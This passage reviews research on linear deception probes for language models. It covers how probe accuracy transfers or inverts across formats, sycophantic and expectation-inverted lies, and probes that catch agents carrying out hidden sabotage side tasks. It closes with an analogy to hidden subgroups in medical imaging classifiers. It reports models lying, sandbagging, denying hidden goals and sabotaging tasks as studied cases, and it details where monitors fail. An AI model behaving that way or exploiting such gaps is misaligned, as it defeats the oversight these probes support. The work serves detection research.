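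Keeping the format constant carries the opposite risk, because a format cue can make transfer look better than it is. *Rift* (2026) reports that a probe on a small Qwen model transferred between lies about geography, science and history with an AUROC of 1.0 in every direction. Each subject had only 12 facts, and the honest and deceptive responses followed the same templates in all three subjects. *Rift* acknowledges that the probe may have learned the template.

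Al Zami and colleagues measured how well wording alone could separate lies from honest answers on the questions about hazardous knowledge. Llama denied knowledge in 125 of its 139 lies and 135 of its 2,000 honest answers, so a rule that flags every denial has an AUROC of 0.916. They also scored 1,000 random directions at layer 40, and the middle 95% of the AUROCs extended up to 0.926. A random direction is as likely as its opposite, so the range should extend down to about 0.07.

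When lies and honest answers differ strongly in wording, almost any direction may separate them, with either sign. If random directions vary as much at layer 20, the inverted AUROC of 0.109 there could come from an unrelated direction that happens to give denials low scores, rather than from a probe that has learned the reverse of deception.

To remove the effect of wording, Al Zami and colleagues kept only replies that read exactly "I do not know the answer." This left 78 lies and 112 honest denials. The instruction-pair probe scored 0.779 at layer 40, above the top of the random range, 0.733. Some signal therefore remains, but the questions still differ in whether the model knows the answer.

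### Pirates, poets and text by other models

Changing the style of a text is less drastic than changing the dataset. Sachin Kumar (2026), in *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs*, fitted probes to four Gemma 3 models with 1 to 27 billion parameters. On factual questions with instructions to answer honestly or falsely, every probe had an AUROC of at least 0.998. Kumar then changed the style of the text in eight ways, including pirate talk, Shakespearean English, slang and sarcasm. Across the eight styles, the mean AUROC was 0.759 for the 4-billion-parameter model and 0.485 for the 27-billion-parameter model.

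Adding four of the styles to the training data repaired most of the damage. On the other four, which the new probes had never seen, the mean AUROC was 0.979 for the smaller model and 0.983 for the larger. The larger model's apparent fragility was therefore due to the narrow training data and not to its size. (The earlier means cover all eight styles, so the comparison is not exact.)

This is what the analysis of negation would predict for a property that never varies in the original training data.

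Even after the repair, the probes may not detect lies. Their labels came from the instruction, the shortcut described in the previous section, and 29% to 41% of the answers labelled deceptive may have been truthful because the model answered correctly anyway. Varying the style breaks the label's link to the style but not its link to the instruction. Transfer between datasets also remained difficult, with AUROCs as low as 0.147, and choosing a better layer did not solve the problem.

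Another source of mismatch is off-policy text, which was written by a model other than the one being probed. *The Impact of Off-Policy Training Data on Probe Generalisation* (Kirch, Dower and colleagues, 2026) compared it with on-policy text, which the probed model wrote itself, for eight behaviours. Off-policy training data could make probes worse, but a change of domain generally did more harm, and the drop was largest for deception. This makes it doubtful that the replication's results were due only to its use of text from the 70-billion-parameter model.

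Researchers at Anthropic obtained similar results with a different kind of detector. They collected lies that open models had told in 12 settings and fine-tuned the same models to say whether they had lied. The AUROC rose from 0.60 to 0.95 on the types of lie used in training but was only about 0.70 to 0.75 on the types left out, so training on on-policy examples did not make the detectors general.

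Transfer works much better when two datasets share a layout. Luikham (2026), in *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception*, gave Llama-3.1-70B a scenario and a true fact, then asked about the fact. Some prompts instructed the model to deceive or be honest. Others only gave it an incentive to deceive, and a second language model judged whether it had deceived. A probe fitted on the spontaneous lies had an AUROC of 0.999 on the instructed ones. The best probe fitted on the instructed lies scored 0.918 on the spontaneous ones.

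The difference-of-means directions for the two settings had a cosine of 0.52 for fabricated answers and 0.44 for omissions, compared with about 0.01 expected by chance, so they overlap considerably but are not the same. Luikham suggests that spontaneous lies may leave subtler traces, which would force a probe to learn something more general. Labeling by the answers' content rather than by the prompt may instead have made the probe less likely to detect the instruction. The study compares two motives for lying within one format, so its success doesn't contradict the failures to transfer between role-play and multiple choice.

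### The FIBS probes

The strongest evidence for transfer across formats comes from *Telling FIBS*. Its training set, FIBS, contains 163,016 transcripts from 28 families of data, such as bargaining games, pressure from users and misreported tool results. The positive examples are falsehoods that contradict well-known facts or something established earlier in the transcript, so the researchers can use the same labels for every language model they probe.

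About three quarters of the transcripts consist of existing data plus a follow-up question, such as whether the assistant answered accurately. The first answer and the reply to the follow-up can each be honest or deceptive, which gives four combinations.

| First answer | Follow-up reply | Label |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Honest | "Yes", it was accurate | Honest |
| Honest | "No", it was not | Falsehood |
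| Deceptive | "Yes", it was accurate | Falsehood |
| Deceptive | "No", it was not | Honest |

If the combinations are equally common, neither the honesty of the first answer nor the word "Yes" predicts the label. A probe has to detect whether the two match, which is another exclusive or. The researchers also balanced the labels overall, controlled for length and number of messages, and limited each family to 8,000 transcripts. They added text written under other instructions where models had produced lies of their own, so that a probe couldn't predict the label from the text's origin.

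They fitted four kinds of probe, each using six layers between 30% and 90% of the model's depth. The simplest averages six linear probes, one per layer. The most flexible, the axial probe, is a small transformer that combines information across tokens and layers. Another, the EFC probe, combines the layers at each token, then uses the mean and covariance of the results across tokens.

At test time, they append a follow-up question and score the transcript twice, once with each answer filled in. For "Did you respond truthfully?", the contrast score is

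C = s("Yes") − s("No"),

where s is the probe's score for a falsehood. After a lie, "Yes" is false and "No" is true, so C should be positive. After an honest answer, it should be negative. If a transcript's format adds the same amount to both scores, that amount cancels, much as it did in the margin score for Gemma's yes-or-no answers. (The linear version converts scores to probabilities before subtracting, so its cancellation is only approximate.) The contrast can't correct a probe whose response to falsehood itself changes sign with the format.

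In the main tests, AI agents used tools to carry out a legitimate task, and in some runs the system prompt also instructed them to pursue a hidden side task. The best probes reached an AUROC of 0.987 on SHADE-Arena, a set of sabotage scenarios, and 0.980 on BashArena, a set of system-administration tasks. The best monitors given only the agent's actions scored 0.977 and 0.976. On the largest Qwen model, with the cut-off set to flag 1% of harmless steps, the EFC probe caught 25 to 28 percentage points more side-task steps than the main text monitor.

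The probes in these results were trained on mostly short conversations and mostly off-policy data, then tested on long agent runs, a large change in format. The results are hard to reconcile with the idea that off-policy probes can't transfer. But the agents were following explicit instructions, which were hidden from the text monitors but could be reflected in the activations. Even in runs with a hidden task, steps before the sabotage counted as negatives, which gives some protection against a probe that detects only the instruction.

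The pooled AUROC of 0.987 also leaves room for the probe to be inverted on one of the 14 scenarios in the SHADE-Arena test. This AUROC means that the probe misorders 1.3% of pairs containing one step from each class. If each class's steps are split evenly across the scenarios, pairs within any one scenario make up only about 0.5% of the total, so the probe could misorder all of them. Even if every misordered pair fell within a scenario, the average AUROC within scenarios would still be about 0.82, so the probe could not be inverted on average.

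The researchers also tested denials that are lies for one model and honest for another. They refitted the probes on FIBS for each of eight models fine-tuned to have a hidden goal and deny it. The axial probe's AUROC was above 0.90 for five of the eight, although Cooney and colleagues had found probes ineffective on such models. Simply comparing how likely the model was to answer "Yes" or "No" to the follow-up did about as well, with a median AUROC of 0.913 against 0.908 for the probe.

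Sandbagging was again the weakest case. The axial probe had an AUROC of 0.63 on a model trained to do badly at maths in English and deny it. The researchers argue that the model may not believe it has the goal of underperforming when it denies it. When they put an example of its underperformance in the conversation, the score rose to 0.93. A low score can therefore mean that the label is wrong about what the model believes. The same could be true when small models read another model's sandbagging.

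These probes may have transferred when the role-play probes didn't because they had hundreds of times more examples, or because the tested models were mostly larger. Every FIBS probe did much worse on the smallest model of each family. On the smallest Nemotron model, the AUROCs were between 0.47 and 0.60 when the earlier reasoning stayed in the transcript. On Kimi K3, a large model, the flexible probes scored 0.98 and the linear version scored 0.89. But the linear version was nearly as good on most other large models, so the added complexity isn't the main reason the probes transferred.

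Variety contributed less than Kumar's repair might suggest. With 15,000 training examples, changing the number of families altered the mean AUROC on SHADE-Arena by at most 0.015. With 39,000, doubling the number from 14 to 28 altered it by at most 0.005. More examples kept improving the results up to the full dataset. The small effect of variety is compatible with Kumar's repair if performance depends on whether the training data separate the label from superficial cues. The follow-up questions already do this within a single family, whereas Kumar's original data came in only one style. *Telling FIBS* does not compare its design with an equally large dataset without this balance, so its results don't show how much the balance contributes. Another response to these failures is to use separate probes for particular threats, as *Building Better Deception Probes Using Targeted Instruction Pairs*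 (2026) recommends.

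## Sycophancy and expected lies: one probe for every kind of falsehood, or several

Language models may represent different kinds of lie in unrelated ways, in which case a developer needs several probes. Or the kinds may share something that a probe fitted on only one of them misses, in which case a single probe fitted on broader data would be enough. Ying and colleagues argue that both views are partly right. According to their truthfulness spectrum hypothesis, some directions in the activations separate truth from falsehood in every domain, some do so in only one, and many are in between.

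### Five kinds of truth and two kinds of lie

The data cover five kinds of truth: definitional (a triangle has three sides), empirical (the boiling point of water), logical (if A implies B and B implies C, then A implies C), fictional (who carried the One Ring to Mordor) and ethical. For the first four, the user asks for a fact and the assistant gives a true or false answer. For ethical truth, the user describes an action and the assistant calls it wrong or not wrong. Some falsehoods contain a "not" and others a wrong number or name, so no single wording identifies them all.

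For the sycophancy data, Llama-3.3-70B first answers science questions without context. It then gets the same questions from a user who claims to be an expert, such as a Stanford physics professor, and who states a preferred answer. If the model switches from its original answer to the user's, this counts as a lie. In the matching honest example, the same user prefers the model's original answer. The model agrees with the user in both examples, so a probe can't separate them by detecting agreement.

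A changed answer isn't always a lie, though. *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize* (Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues, 2026) found that a hint about the user's opinion sometimes changes a model's answer at random, in either direction. Ying and colleagues kept only answers the model had been confident about, and got similar results when they instead kept only questions it had originally answered correctly. Neither filter rules out that the model came to believe the expert.

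In the expectation-inverted data, the prompt tells the model to pretend to be a dishonest person. The user expects falsehoods, so Ying and colleagues label false statements as honest and true statements as lies.

They fitted logistic probes at layer 33 and scored each dataset separately.

| Fitted on | Tested on | AUROC |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Definitional truth | Empirical truth | 0.99 |
| Any of the five kinds of truth | Sycophantic and expectation-inverted lies | about 0.55 |
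| Sycophantic lies | Definitional truth | 0.60 |
| Expectation-inverted lies | The five kinds of truth | about 0.28 |
| All domains together | Each domain | about equal to the best single-domain probe |

The AUROC of 0.28 may come from the labels rather than from a reversal in the model's representation of truth. Every statement labelled honest in the expectation-inverted data is false, so a probe that picks up literal truth there learns it with the opposite sign. If the researchers had labelled those statements by literal truth, the same fit would have produced the opposite direction, with an AUROC of about 0.72.

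### How pooling cures an inversion

The two-direction model of negation applies here too. Let t and e be perpendicular vectors for literal truth and the expected answer. In the five kinds of truth, an honest statement is both true and expected, so honest and dishonest examples differ by e + t (leaving out a common factor). In the expectation-inverted data, an honest statement is expected but false, so they differ by e − t. As with negations, a difference-of-means probe fitted on one dataset inverts on the other if t is longer than e, and t cancels if both datasets contribute equally to the fit.

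This simple model predicts the same sign in both directions of transfer, but the measured AUROCs were on opposite sides of 0.5. The real probes were logistic regressions and the noise differs between datasets, so the model explains the fix better than the exact figures.

In the constructed deception probe, pooling caused the inversion because one stratum supplied most of the lies and the other most of the honest answers. Here, lies and honest answers are equally common in the sycophancy pairs and in most of the statement data, so the domain barely predicts the label, and the joint probe has to rely on what separates the classes within each domain. Adding the expectation-inverted data also separates literal truth from the expected answer, which more facts of the original kind could not do because the two match in those facts.

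The fix worked with only about 600 expectation-inverted examples among some 15,000. A difference-of-means probe that weighted every example equally would have kept most of t. Logistic regression can do better because misclassified examples dominate its loss, even when they come from a small subpopulation.

Even if a joint probe works on every tested domain, the domains may not share a truth feature. Suppose true and false statements separate along a different direction in each of ten domains, u₁ to u₁₀, and these directions are all orthogonal. The sum w = u₁ + … + u₁₀ ranks every domain correctly, because w · uₖ = |uₖ|² for each of them. On an eleventh domain whose direction is orthogonal to the other ten, the probe would be at chance. The tests used held-out examples from the domains in the fit, so they can't distinguish such a sum from a feature that would generalize to new domains.

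### When two probes' scores are correlated

Ying and colleagues looked for a geometric measure that predicts which probes transfer. The ordinary cosine between two probe directions is near zero for most pairs, including many that transfer well. The activations have 8,192 dimensions but vary mainly along fewer than 200 directions. A probe's weights on the remaining directions hardly affect its scores, but they do affect its cosine with other probes.

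The Mahalanobis cosine similarity corrects for this:

cos_Σ(w_A, w_B) = w_AᵀΣw_B / (√(w_AᵀΣw_A) · √(w_BᵀΣw_B)).

Here w_A is the probe to be transferred, w_B is a reference probe fitted on the test domain, and Σ is the covariance matrix of the test activations. The numerator is the covariance between the two probes' scores on the test data, and the square roots are the scores' standard deviations, so the measure is the correlation between the two sets of scores. If the reference probe ranks the test examples well, a transferred probe whose scores correlate positively with the reference's will also rank them well, and one whose scores correlate negatively will rank them in reverse.

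In a two-dimensional example, suppose true statements in the test domain average (2, 0.5) and false ones average (−2, −0.5). Within each class, the two coordinates vary independently, with standard deviations of 2 and 0.5. The best reference direction is then (1, 4).

| Probe | Ordinary cosine with (1, 4) | Mahalanobis cosine | AUROC |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| (1, 4) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.98 |
| (1, 0) | 0.24 | 0.87 | 0.92 |
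| (−1, 1) | 0.51 | −0.72 | 0.15 |

By ordinary cosine similarity, (−1, 1) is closer to the reference than (1, 0) is. But its scores depend mostly on each input's first number, which varies far more than the second and has a negative weight.

On the truth and deception datasets, a linear fit to the Mahalanobis cosine accounted for 98% of the variance in transfer AUROC, compared with 56% for the ordinary cosine. Ying, Hase and Kriegeskorte (2026), in *Comparing Linear Probes with Mahalanobis Cosine Similarity*, proved why the relationship is nearly linear. Let s be the difference between the two classes' average scores divided by the standard deviation within a class. For balanced classes with normally distributed scores, AUROC is Φ(s/√2). If the reference separates the classes very well, the Mahalanobis cosine is close to s/√(4 + s²). Both are S-shaped functions of s with similar curvature,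 so plotting one against the other gives nearly a straight line. At s = 0 the cosine is 0 and the AUROC is 0.5, so a negative cosine means an AUROC below 0.5. The AUROC of 0.28 above corresponds to a cosine of about −0.38.

The relationship held with an R² of at least 0.93 in two other models, at other layers, and for other tasks, such as classifying an author's gender. On a set of general language benchmarks, the Mahalanobis cosine reached 0.94 and the ordinary cosine only 0.06. The R² of the Mahalanobis cosine on the truth and deception datasets fell to 0.79 when the reference was a difference-of-means probe.

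None of this lets a developer predict an inversion without labelled examples from the test domain, which are needed to fit the reference probe. A developer who has those examples can compute the AUROC directly. Ying, Hase and Kriegeskorte suggest finding the reference without labels, for instance by contrast-consistent search. That method doesn't determine the sign of its probe, so it might predict how strongly a transferred probe separates the classes but not which class the probe scores higher.

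### Removing one direction at a time

Ying and colleagues developed Stratified INLP to show that general and specific directions coexist. It adapts iterative nullspace projection (INLP), which *Null It Out* (2020) introduced for removing protected attributes from a model's representations.

1. Fit a probe v on all domains together.
2. Remove that direction from every activation by replacing h with h − (v · h / |v|²) v.
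3. Fit a new probe on what remains, and repeat. Each new direction is at right angles to the earlier ones.
4. Do the same for smaller groups of domains that still share directions.
5. Fit and remove probes in each domain separately.

No later probe can use the direction v. For example, with v = (3, 4), the activation (5, 0) becomes (3.2, −2.4), which scores 3 × 3.2 − 4 × 2.4 = 0 on v.

The first general direction classified between 85% (logical truth) and 100% (insider trading) of examples correctly, and the next four also did well in every domain. The directions from the last step remained accurate in their own domain but were near chance elsewhere. The main text and the appendix disagree on how many directions the fourth step removed. An ordinary single-domain probe mixes general and domain-specific directions, so it can work perfectly in its own domain while depending on a signal that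 other domains lack.

If a probe relied on directions that perform at chance in a new domain, transferring it there would weaken it but wouldn't reverse its sign. A reversal requires a direction that separates the classes in both domains but with opposite signs, as literal truth does in the factual and expectation-inverted data. Stratified INLP probably removes such a direction in its fourth step, when it fits the factual domains as a group, so the conflict no longer appears in the final step.

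A second experiment erased everything that linearly predicts one kind of truth, then refitted the probes. The refitted probes still worked in their own domains but no longer transferred to some of the others. Ying and colleagues fitted a model of overlapping subspaces to these results, which assigned most of the capacity to subspaces shared by three to six domains. But every shared direction in the model helps transfer, so it can't represent an AUROC below 0.5.

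### Steering, and the effect of chat training

Ying and colleagues also tested whether these directions affect a model's answers. For 1,024 factual questions, they added each direction to the activations of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and measured the ratio of the correct answer's probability to that of a wrong answer of the same type, such as another person's name. Domain-specific directions raised the logarithm of this ratio by 0.05 on average, which increases the ratio by about 5%. The general direction lowered the logarithm by 0.07, and the sycophancy-specific direction lowered it even more.

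These effects are small, and the test used only factual questions. That favors directions fitted on facts over the general direction, which also had to fit sycophantic lies. The result is a reason not to assume that a good monitoring direction is also a good steering direction, but it isn't evidence that models never use general directions.

Chat training seems to make models represent sycophantic lies less like other kinds of falsehood. Probes fitted on four of the five kinds of truth (all but the ethical) had an AUROC of 0.74 on sycophantic lies in the base versions of the 8- and 70-billion-parameter Llama models, but 0.59 and 0.62 in the chat versions. In the Qwen models, the probe directions became similarly less aligned only when the researchers used a much heavier penalty on the weights. Ying and colleagues suggest that this change may explain why chat models are more sycophantic, but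 comparing models before and after training can't show which change caused the other.

### The case for several probes

In *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, Natarajan, Jain and colleagues conclude that developers should decide which kinds of deception they worry about and fit a probe for each. They used Apollo's instruction pairs, which train a probe to distinguish honest instructions from dishonest ones.

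Across 2,000 probes fitted on Gemma-2-9B with different combinations of settings, the choice of instruction pair accounted for 70.6% of the variance in AUROC, compared with 2.7% for the layer, 2.5% for the set of facts and 0.6% for the choice of tokens. On Llama-3.3-70B, the instruction pair accounted for 71.0%.

These shares depend on the range of settings tested. The Gemma probes covered only three layers, whereas in the Liars' Bench tests changing the layer was enough to turn an inverted probe into a good one. The sets of facts differed in subject and sentence structure, but all were lists of statements, and none included lies told for a purpose. So the 2.5% doesn't mean that training data in general matter little.

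Next, Natarajan and colleagues wrote instruction pairs for 16 types of deception, such as bluffing, concealment and forgery, and tested the resulting probes on ten datasets.

| Instruction pair | Mean AUROC |
| --- | --- |
| Apollo's standard pair | 0.689 |
| One pair for all datasets, chosen on 150 separate examples | 0.721 |
| The best of the 16 for each dataset, chosen on that dataset | 0.797 |

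The last row overestimates performance because the best probe was chosen on the test data, but the result isn't all luck. When the researchers chose the best probe on one half of a dataset, it also came first on the other half 45% of the time, against 6% by chance. When they generated test data for each of the 16 types, the matching probe beat the standard one in 12 cases but was among the top three in only eight. Many of the probes gave similar scores, so there are probably far fewer than 16 distinct directions.

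The biggest gain came on questions from MASK, a benchmark that pressures models to lie about facts they know. The standard probe's ranking was inverted on these questions, with an AUROC of 0.374, about three standard deviations below chance. A probe for dishonesty under pressure scored 0.697. Reversing the standard probe's sign would have given 0.626, so most of the improvement came from correcting the direction of the ranking.

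One example suggests how the inversion arises. The model was prompted to act as a Boeing spokesperson who must protect the company's reputation, and a customer asked whether Boeing knew about software faults in the 737 MAX. The model answered truthfully, but the standard probe flagged the answer as deceptive. Natarajan and colleagues suggest that the probe responds when the model departs from what its role requires.

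In their expectation-inverted data, Ying and colleagues label a true statement dishonest if the prompt called for a false one, whereas MASK labels a spokesperson's truthful answer honest even when the prompt pushes for a lie. Apollo's pairs use nearly the same "dishonest person" instruction as Ying and colleagues but label everything that follows it deceptive, including the false statements that Ying and colleagues label honest. A probe that satisfies one definition could therefore reverse sign under another, even if it was fitted correctly. Before choosing between one probe and several, a developer has to decide whether "lie" means a falsehood, a breach of what the user expects, or obedience to an instruction to deceive.

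The term "single probe" also has a different meaning in each study. Natarajan and colleagues fitted the universal probe in the table on one instruction pair, while Ying and colleagues fitted their joint probe on labelled examples from every domain. When Natarajan and colleagues fitted probes directly on each of the ten datasets, they reached at least 0.993 on nine of them. Their results show that no single instruction pair they tried suits every dataset, but a good joint probe could still exist.

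### Dropping the components that disagree

Selecting principal components keeps the original training data but restricts the probe to some of the components. Yoo and Skapars chose them with a greedy search. Starting with no components, the search tries adding each of the first 100 from the role-play activations, refits the probe on role-play each time, and keeps the one that most improves AUROC on the new task. It repeats this until no addition raises AUROC by more than 0.001.

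Removing a component can correct an inversion without changing the sign of any weight. Suppose a role-play probe has weights of 2, 1 and 1 on three uncorrelated components. In the new task, lies differ from honest answers by −1, +0.5 and +0.5 on those components, so their average score is lower by 1 (−2 + 0.5 + 0.5 = −1). Without the first component, their average score is higher by 1.

Neither variance nor the weights of the original role-play probe identified the components that transfer best. On insider-trading reports and sandbagging, a probe on the highest-variance components did far worse than one on the same number of components chosen by greedy search. The components that the role-play probe weighted most heavily transferred no better than the full activations. The greedy search selected 34 components in total for three new tasks, and only five were useful for more than one task.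 The subspace that transfers therefore depends largely on the target task, which favours using several probes, even though all the weights came from the same role-play data.

In *Do Linear Probes Generalize Better in Persona Coordinates?*, Mahadik and Skapars (2026) chose components without using the new task. They had a small Llama model answer questions as deceptive characters, such as a spin doctor, and honest ones, such as a whistleblower. They then found the main directions along which the characters' average activations differed. Probes restricted to three of these directions transferred better between most pairs of datasets, though some did worse on the dataset they were fitted on. The smallest test set had only 22 examples, so chance alone could move an AUROC on it by more than 0.1.

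### A kind of lie that nobody has labelled

Even "sycophancy" covers several subpopulations. The five sycophancy datasets of Mahadik and Skapars formed two clusters, and probes transferred well within each cluster but poorly between them. *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026) compared sycophancy about facts with sycophancy about opinions. Applying a probe fitted on one kind to the other lowered AUROC by 0.06 to 0.07 in a Gemma model and by 0.22 to 0.30 in a Llama model. A probe fitted on both did at least as well as the separate probes, so joint fitting works once a developer has labelled examples of each kind.

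A probe is much less reliable on a kind of falsehood missing from its training data. In *Beyond Liars' Bench*, Moustafa, Feser and Mai (2026) added fabrications, omissions and exaggerations to the training data and tested the probes on a Mistral model's false denials of hazardous knowledge. Five types of probe at two depths had AUROCs between 0.12 and 0.19, while probes trained on such denials reached about 0.95. Training on all three forms of lie together did not give the best result on any test set.

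Moustafa and colleagues infer that the model represents fabrication and false denial in opposite ways. The wording of the denials could be a simpler explanation, since Al Zami and colleagues found that even random directions could separate Llama's lies from its honest answers on the same kind of questions, with either sign. In either case, the added variety did not stop the probes from inverting.

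The fine-tuned detectors of Hopkins and colleagues did not reverse sign on average, but training them on more types of lie did not help them detect types left out of training. Detectors transferred between similar settings, such as a model denying that it can draw with text characters and one pretending to be weak at chess. The probes in *Telling FIBS*, which were trained on a far larger and more carefully balanced dataset, remain the main evidence that one probe can detect different kinds of falsehood.

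The relevant test for a joint probe is to fit it on all but one kind of lie and score the missing kind separately. Ying and colleagues warn that new types of deception may evade even a broadly trained detector. A probe that does well on known kinds of lie could still reverse sign on a new one.

A developer with several probes faces the same uncertainty and also has to choose which probe to trust. There may be no probe for the type of lie being told, and targeted probes lose their advantage if nobody knows that type in advance. The developer could avoid choosing by running all 16 probes and flagging an answer whenever any of them does, but if each wrongly flags 1% of honest answers, together they could wrongly flag up to 16%.

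## Medical images with unlabelled subgroups: finding strata by clustering

A developer can't test a probe on a kind of lie that nobody has labelled, and radiologists have the same problem with kinds of disease. The label "lung cancer" covers solid and less dense tumours, both in the centre of the lung and near its edge. A classifier could miss one of these kinds with little effect on its overall score. In *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*, Oakden-Rayner, Dunnmon and colleagues (2020) call this hidden stratification. They mean that the data contain unrecognised subsets of cases that may affect a model's training, its measured performance and, most importantly, patient outcomes.

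### Collapsed lungs with and without a drain

Their main example is pneumothorax, a collapsed lung with air between it and the chest wall. The usual treatment is a chest drain, a tube that lets the air out and is easy to see on an X-ray. An untreated pneumothorax can kill, so detecting the cases without a drain matters most.

Oakden-Rayner and colleagues examined a neural network trained on 112,120 chest X-rays from the National Institutes of Health, which also supplied some of the images in the pneumonia study by Zech and colleagues. A radiologist labelled each test image by whether it showed a chest drain.

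| Pneumothorax cases | AUROC | Cases caught when half of the negatives are wrongly flagged |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All | 0.87 | 94% |
| With a drain | 0.94 | 99% |
| Without a drain | 0.77 | 85% |

An alarm was right 90% of the time on images with a drain and 60% of the time on images without one.

About 80% of the test cases had a drain, but that share doesn't quite match the published overall AUROC of 0.87. If cases with and without drains were compared with the same negatives, the overall AUROC would be 0.8 × 0.94 + 0.2 × 0.77 = 0.91. A share of 59% would give 0.87. *Slicing Through Bias* (Olesen, Weng and colleagues, 2024) used drain labels for 3,543 random pneumothorax cases from the same collection, in which only 49.5% of the men and 42.8% of the women had drains. The share affects the overall AUROC but not the gap between 0.94 and 0.77.

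Both of those split only the positive cases by drain, so neither is an AUROC within a stratum in the sense of the earlier sections. Rueckel, Huemmer and colleagues (2021), in *Pneumothorax detection in chest radiographs*, split both classes. In their 3,062 X-rays of patients lying down, 75% of the one-sided pneumothorax cases had a tube, compared with 13% of the controls. One of their networks reached an AUROC of up to 0.856 when the cases had tubes and the controls didn't. A network that relies on tubes should do worst when the controls have tubes and the cases don't, but even there Rueckel and colleagues describe the network's ability to discriminate as lost, not reversed.

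For a later network, they outlined the edge of the collapsed lung in every positive training image. The AUROC rose from 0.601 to 0.831 on cases without tubes and from 0.767 to 0.892 on cases with them, so the gap narrowed from 0.17 to 0.06. The new training data also came from more hospitals, which may account for part of the improvement.

Seah, Tang and colleagues (2021) tested a commercial model on 2,557 chest X-ray studies in *Do comprehensive deep learning algorithms suffer from hidden stratification?*, which Oakden-Rayner co-wrote. The model's overall AUROC for simple pneumothorax was 0.981, and it was not significantly lower in any subgroup they examined, including those defined by drains, fractures and the patient's position. They chose the subgroups in advance, so the model could still perform worse in others.

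### Listing, auditing and clustering

Oakden-Rayner and colleagues compare three ways to look for such subgroups. One is schema completion, which means listing the subclasses in advance and labelling the test data for each. A professional body could agree on the list, which would make results comparable. But the labelling takes a lot of expert time, and labelling every possible subclass is practically impossible. The method misses any subclass the list leaves out, and a new treatment or disease can make the list obsolete.

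In error auditing, an expert looks through a model's mistakes for patterns. This is how a radiologist noticed that many of the missed pneumothorax cases had no chest drain. Auditing takes less work because only suspicious subgroups need labels. But it depends on what the auditor can see, and a rare subgroup may have too few examples to notice, even if its error rate is very high.

In clustering, an algorithm proposes the subgroups. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues took the network's internal features for all the test images in one class and applied k-means, which divides points into k groups around k centres. They tried two to five groups and looked for pairs of clusters with very different error rates. For pneumothorax, 17% of the images in the high-error cluster had drains, compared with 84% in the low-error cluster. An expert comparing the two clusters would probably notice the difference.

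The same procedure failed on MURA, a collection of bone and joint X-rays labelled normal or abnormal. Degenerative joint disease made up 43% of the abnormal images and was much harder to detect than the rest, but only 12% of the high-error cluster and 8% of the low-error cluster. Clustering can find a subgroup only if the features separate it, and someone still has to work out what the images in each cluster have in common.

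### When hidden strata did harm

Oakden-Rayner and colleagues expected worse performance on subgroups that are rare, have less accurate labels, show only subtle visible signs, or lack a feature that usually accompanies the label without causing it. They found examples of each kind.

| Task | Measure | All cases | Subgroup | Condition |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hip fracture | Sensitivity | 0.981 | 0.911 (cervical fractures) | Rare |
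| Hip fracture | Sensitivity | 0.981 | 0.900 (subtle fractures) | Subtle signs, also rare |
| Bone and joint abnormality | AUROC | 0.91 | 0.76 (degenerative joint disease) | Poor labels, subtle signs |
| Pneumothorax | AUROC | 0.87 | 0.77 (no drain) | Missing companion feature |

The conditions overlap in the medical data, so the researchers tested two of them separately on CIFAR-100, a set of 60,000 everyday images in 20 classes with five subclasses each. Removing three quarters of the mountain images from the training data lowered accuracy on mountains from 0.90 to 0.71, while accuracy on the whole class fell only from 0.87 to 0.82. When they instead gave a quarter of the mountain images random labels, accuracy on mountains fell to 0.73. But rarity isn't always harmful. Images with metal implants made up only 11% of the abnormal bone X-rays, and the network detected them with an AUROC of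 0.98, probably because metal is conspicuous.

The missing companion feature is the condition most relevant to inverted probes, because a classifier misled by a feature that usually accompanies the label can have an AUROC below 0.5. Rare examples, random label errors and subtle signs mostly leave a classifier with too little information, which moves its AUROC towards 0.5.

### GEORGE: training against the worst cluster

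In *No Subclass Left Behind*, Sohoni, Dunnmon and colleagues (2022) used clustering to improve the classifier as well as to examine it. Their method, GEORGE, has four steps.

1. Train an ordinary classifier on the broad class labels.
2. Take the activations from its last hidden layer and compress them to a few dimensions.
3. Cluster each class separately. An automatic score sets the number of clusters, and a further split looks for small groups that ordinary clustering misses.
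4. Train a new classifier with the clusters as groups, minimising the loss of whichever group is doing worst.

The last step is worst-group training, also called group distributionally robust optimisation. It looks for the classifier f that minimises

max_g (1/n_g) Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ),

where the sum covers the n_g examples in group g and ℓ is the loss on one example. Suppose 95% of the examples belong to a common group with an average loss of 0.1, and 5% to a rare group with an average loss of 2. The overall average is 0.195. A second classifier has losses of 0.3 and 0.4, for an average of 0.305. Ordinary training prefers the first classifier, and worst-group training prefers the second because its worst loss is 0.4 instead of 2.

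Sohoni and colleagues expect useful clusters because a difference in accuracy between two subclasses of a class implies that they are at least partly separable in the last hidden layer. If their distributions there were identical, the classifier would be equally accurate on both. A larger difference in accuracy implies more separation.

The table compares ordinary training with GEORGE and with worst-group training on the true subclass labels. The first two rows give accuracy on the worst subclass, and the third gives the AUROC when the only benign lesions included are those that needed a biopsy.

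| Task | Ordinary training | GEORGE | True subclass labels |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Handwritten digits, below five or not | 93.9% | 95.7% | 96.8% |
| Faces, blond or not | 40.3% | 53.7% | 89.3% |
| Skin lesions, malignant or benign | 0.875 | 0.876 | 0.875 |

On a fourth task, distinguishing land birds from water birds, 95% of the training images showed the bird against its usual background. GEORGE raised accuracy on the worst combination of bird and background from 63.3% to 76.2%. When the validation set used to choose the final version contained more of the unusual combinations, GEORGE reached 83.3%, compared with 60.7% for ordinary training. Across all the tasks, GEORGE reduced the error on the worst subclass by an average of 22%, compared with 51% for training with the true subclass labels.

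The results on faces show why the method fell short. Only 6% of the blond people in the training data were men. One cluster contained 88% of these men, but they made up only 14% of that cluster, so worst-group training mostly emphasised other faces. When Sohoni and colleagues instead clustered features from a large pretrained image model, blond men made up 93% of the matching cluster and accuracy on the worst subclass rose to 87.3%. On the other three tasks, the pretrained features gave worse results than the classifier's own, and they had no automatic way to choose between the two sets of features.

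On the skin lesion images, GEORGE found a subgroup on which the ordinary classifier did worse, but couldn't improve performance there. Nearly half of the benign images contained a brightly coloured patch, which made them easy to classify. In 70% of runs, clustering also split the benign images without patches into a group that mostly needed a biopsy and groups that mostly didn't. The ordinary classifier's AUROC was 0.957 overall but 0.875 on the biopsied group. Even using the true subclass labels didn't improve performance on that group, so these lesions may be hard to classify from the images.

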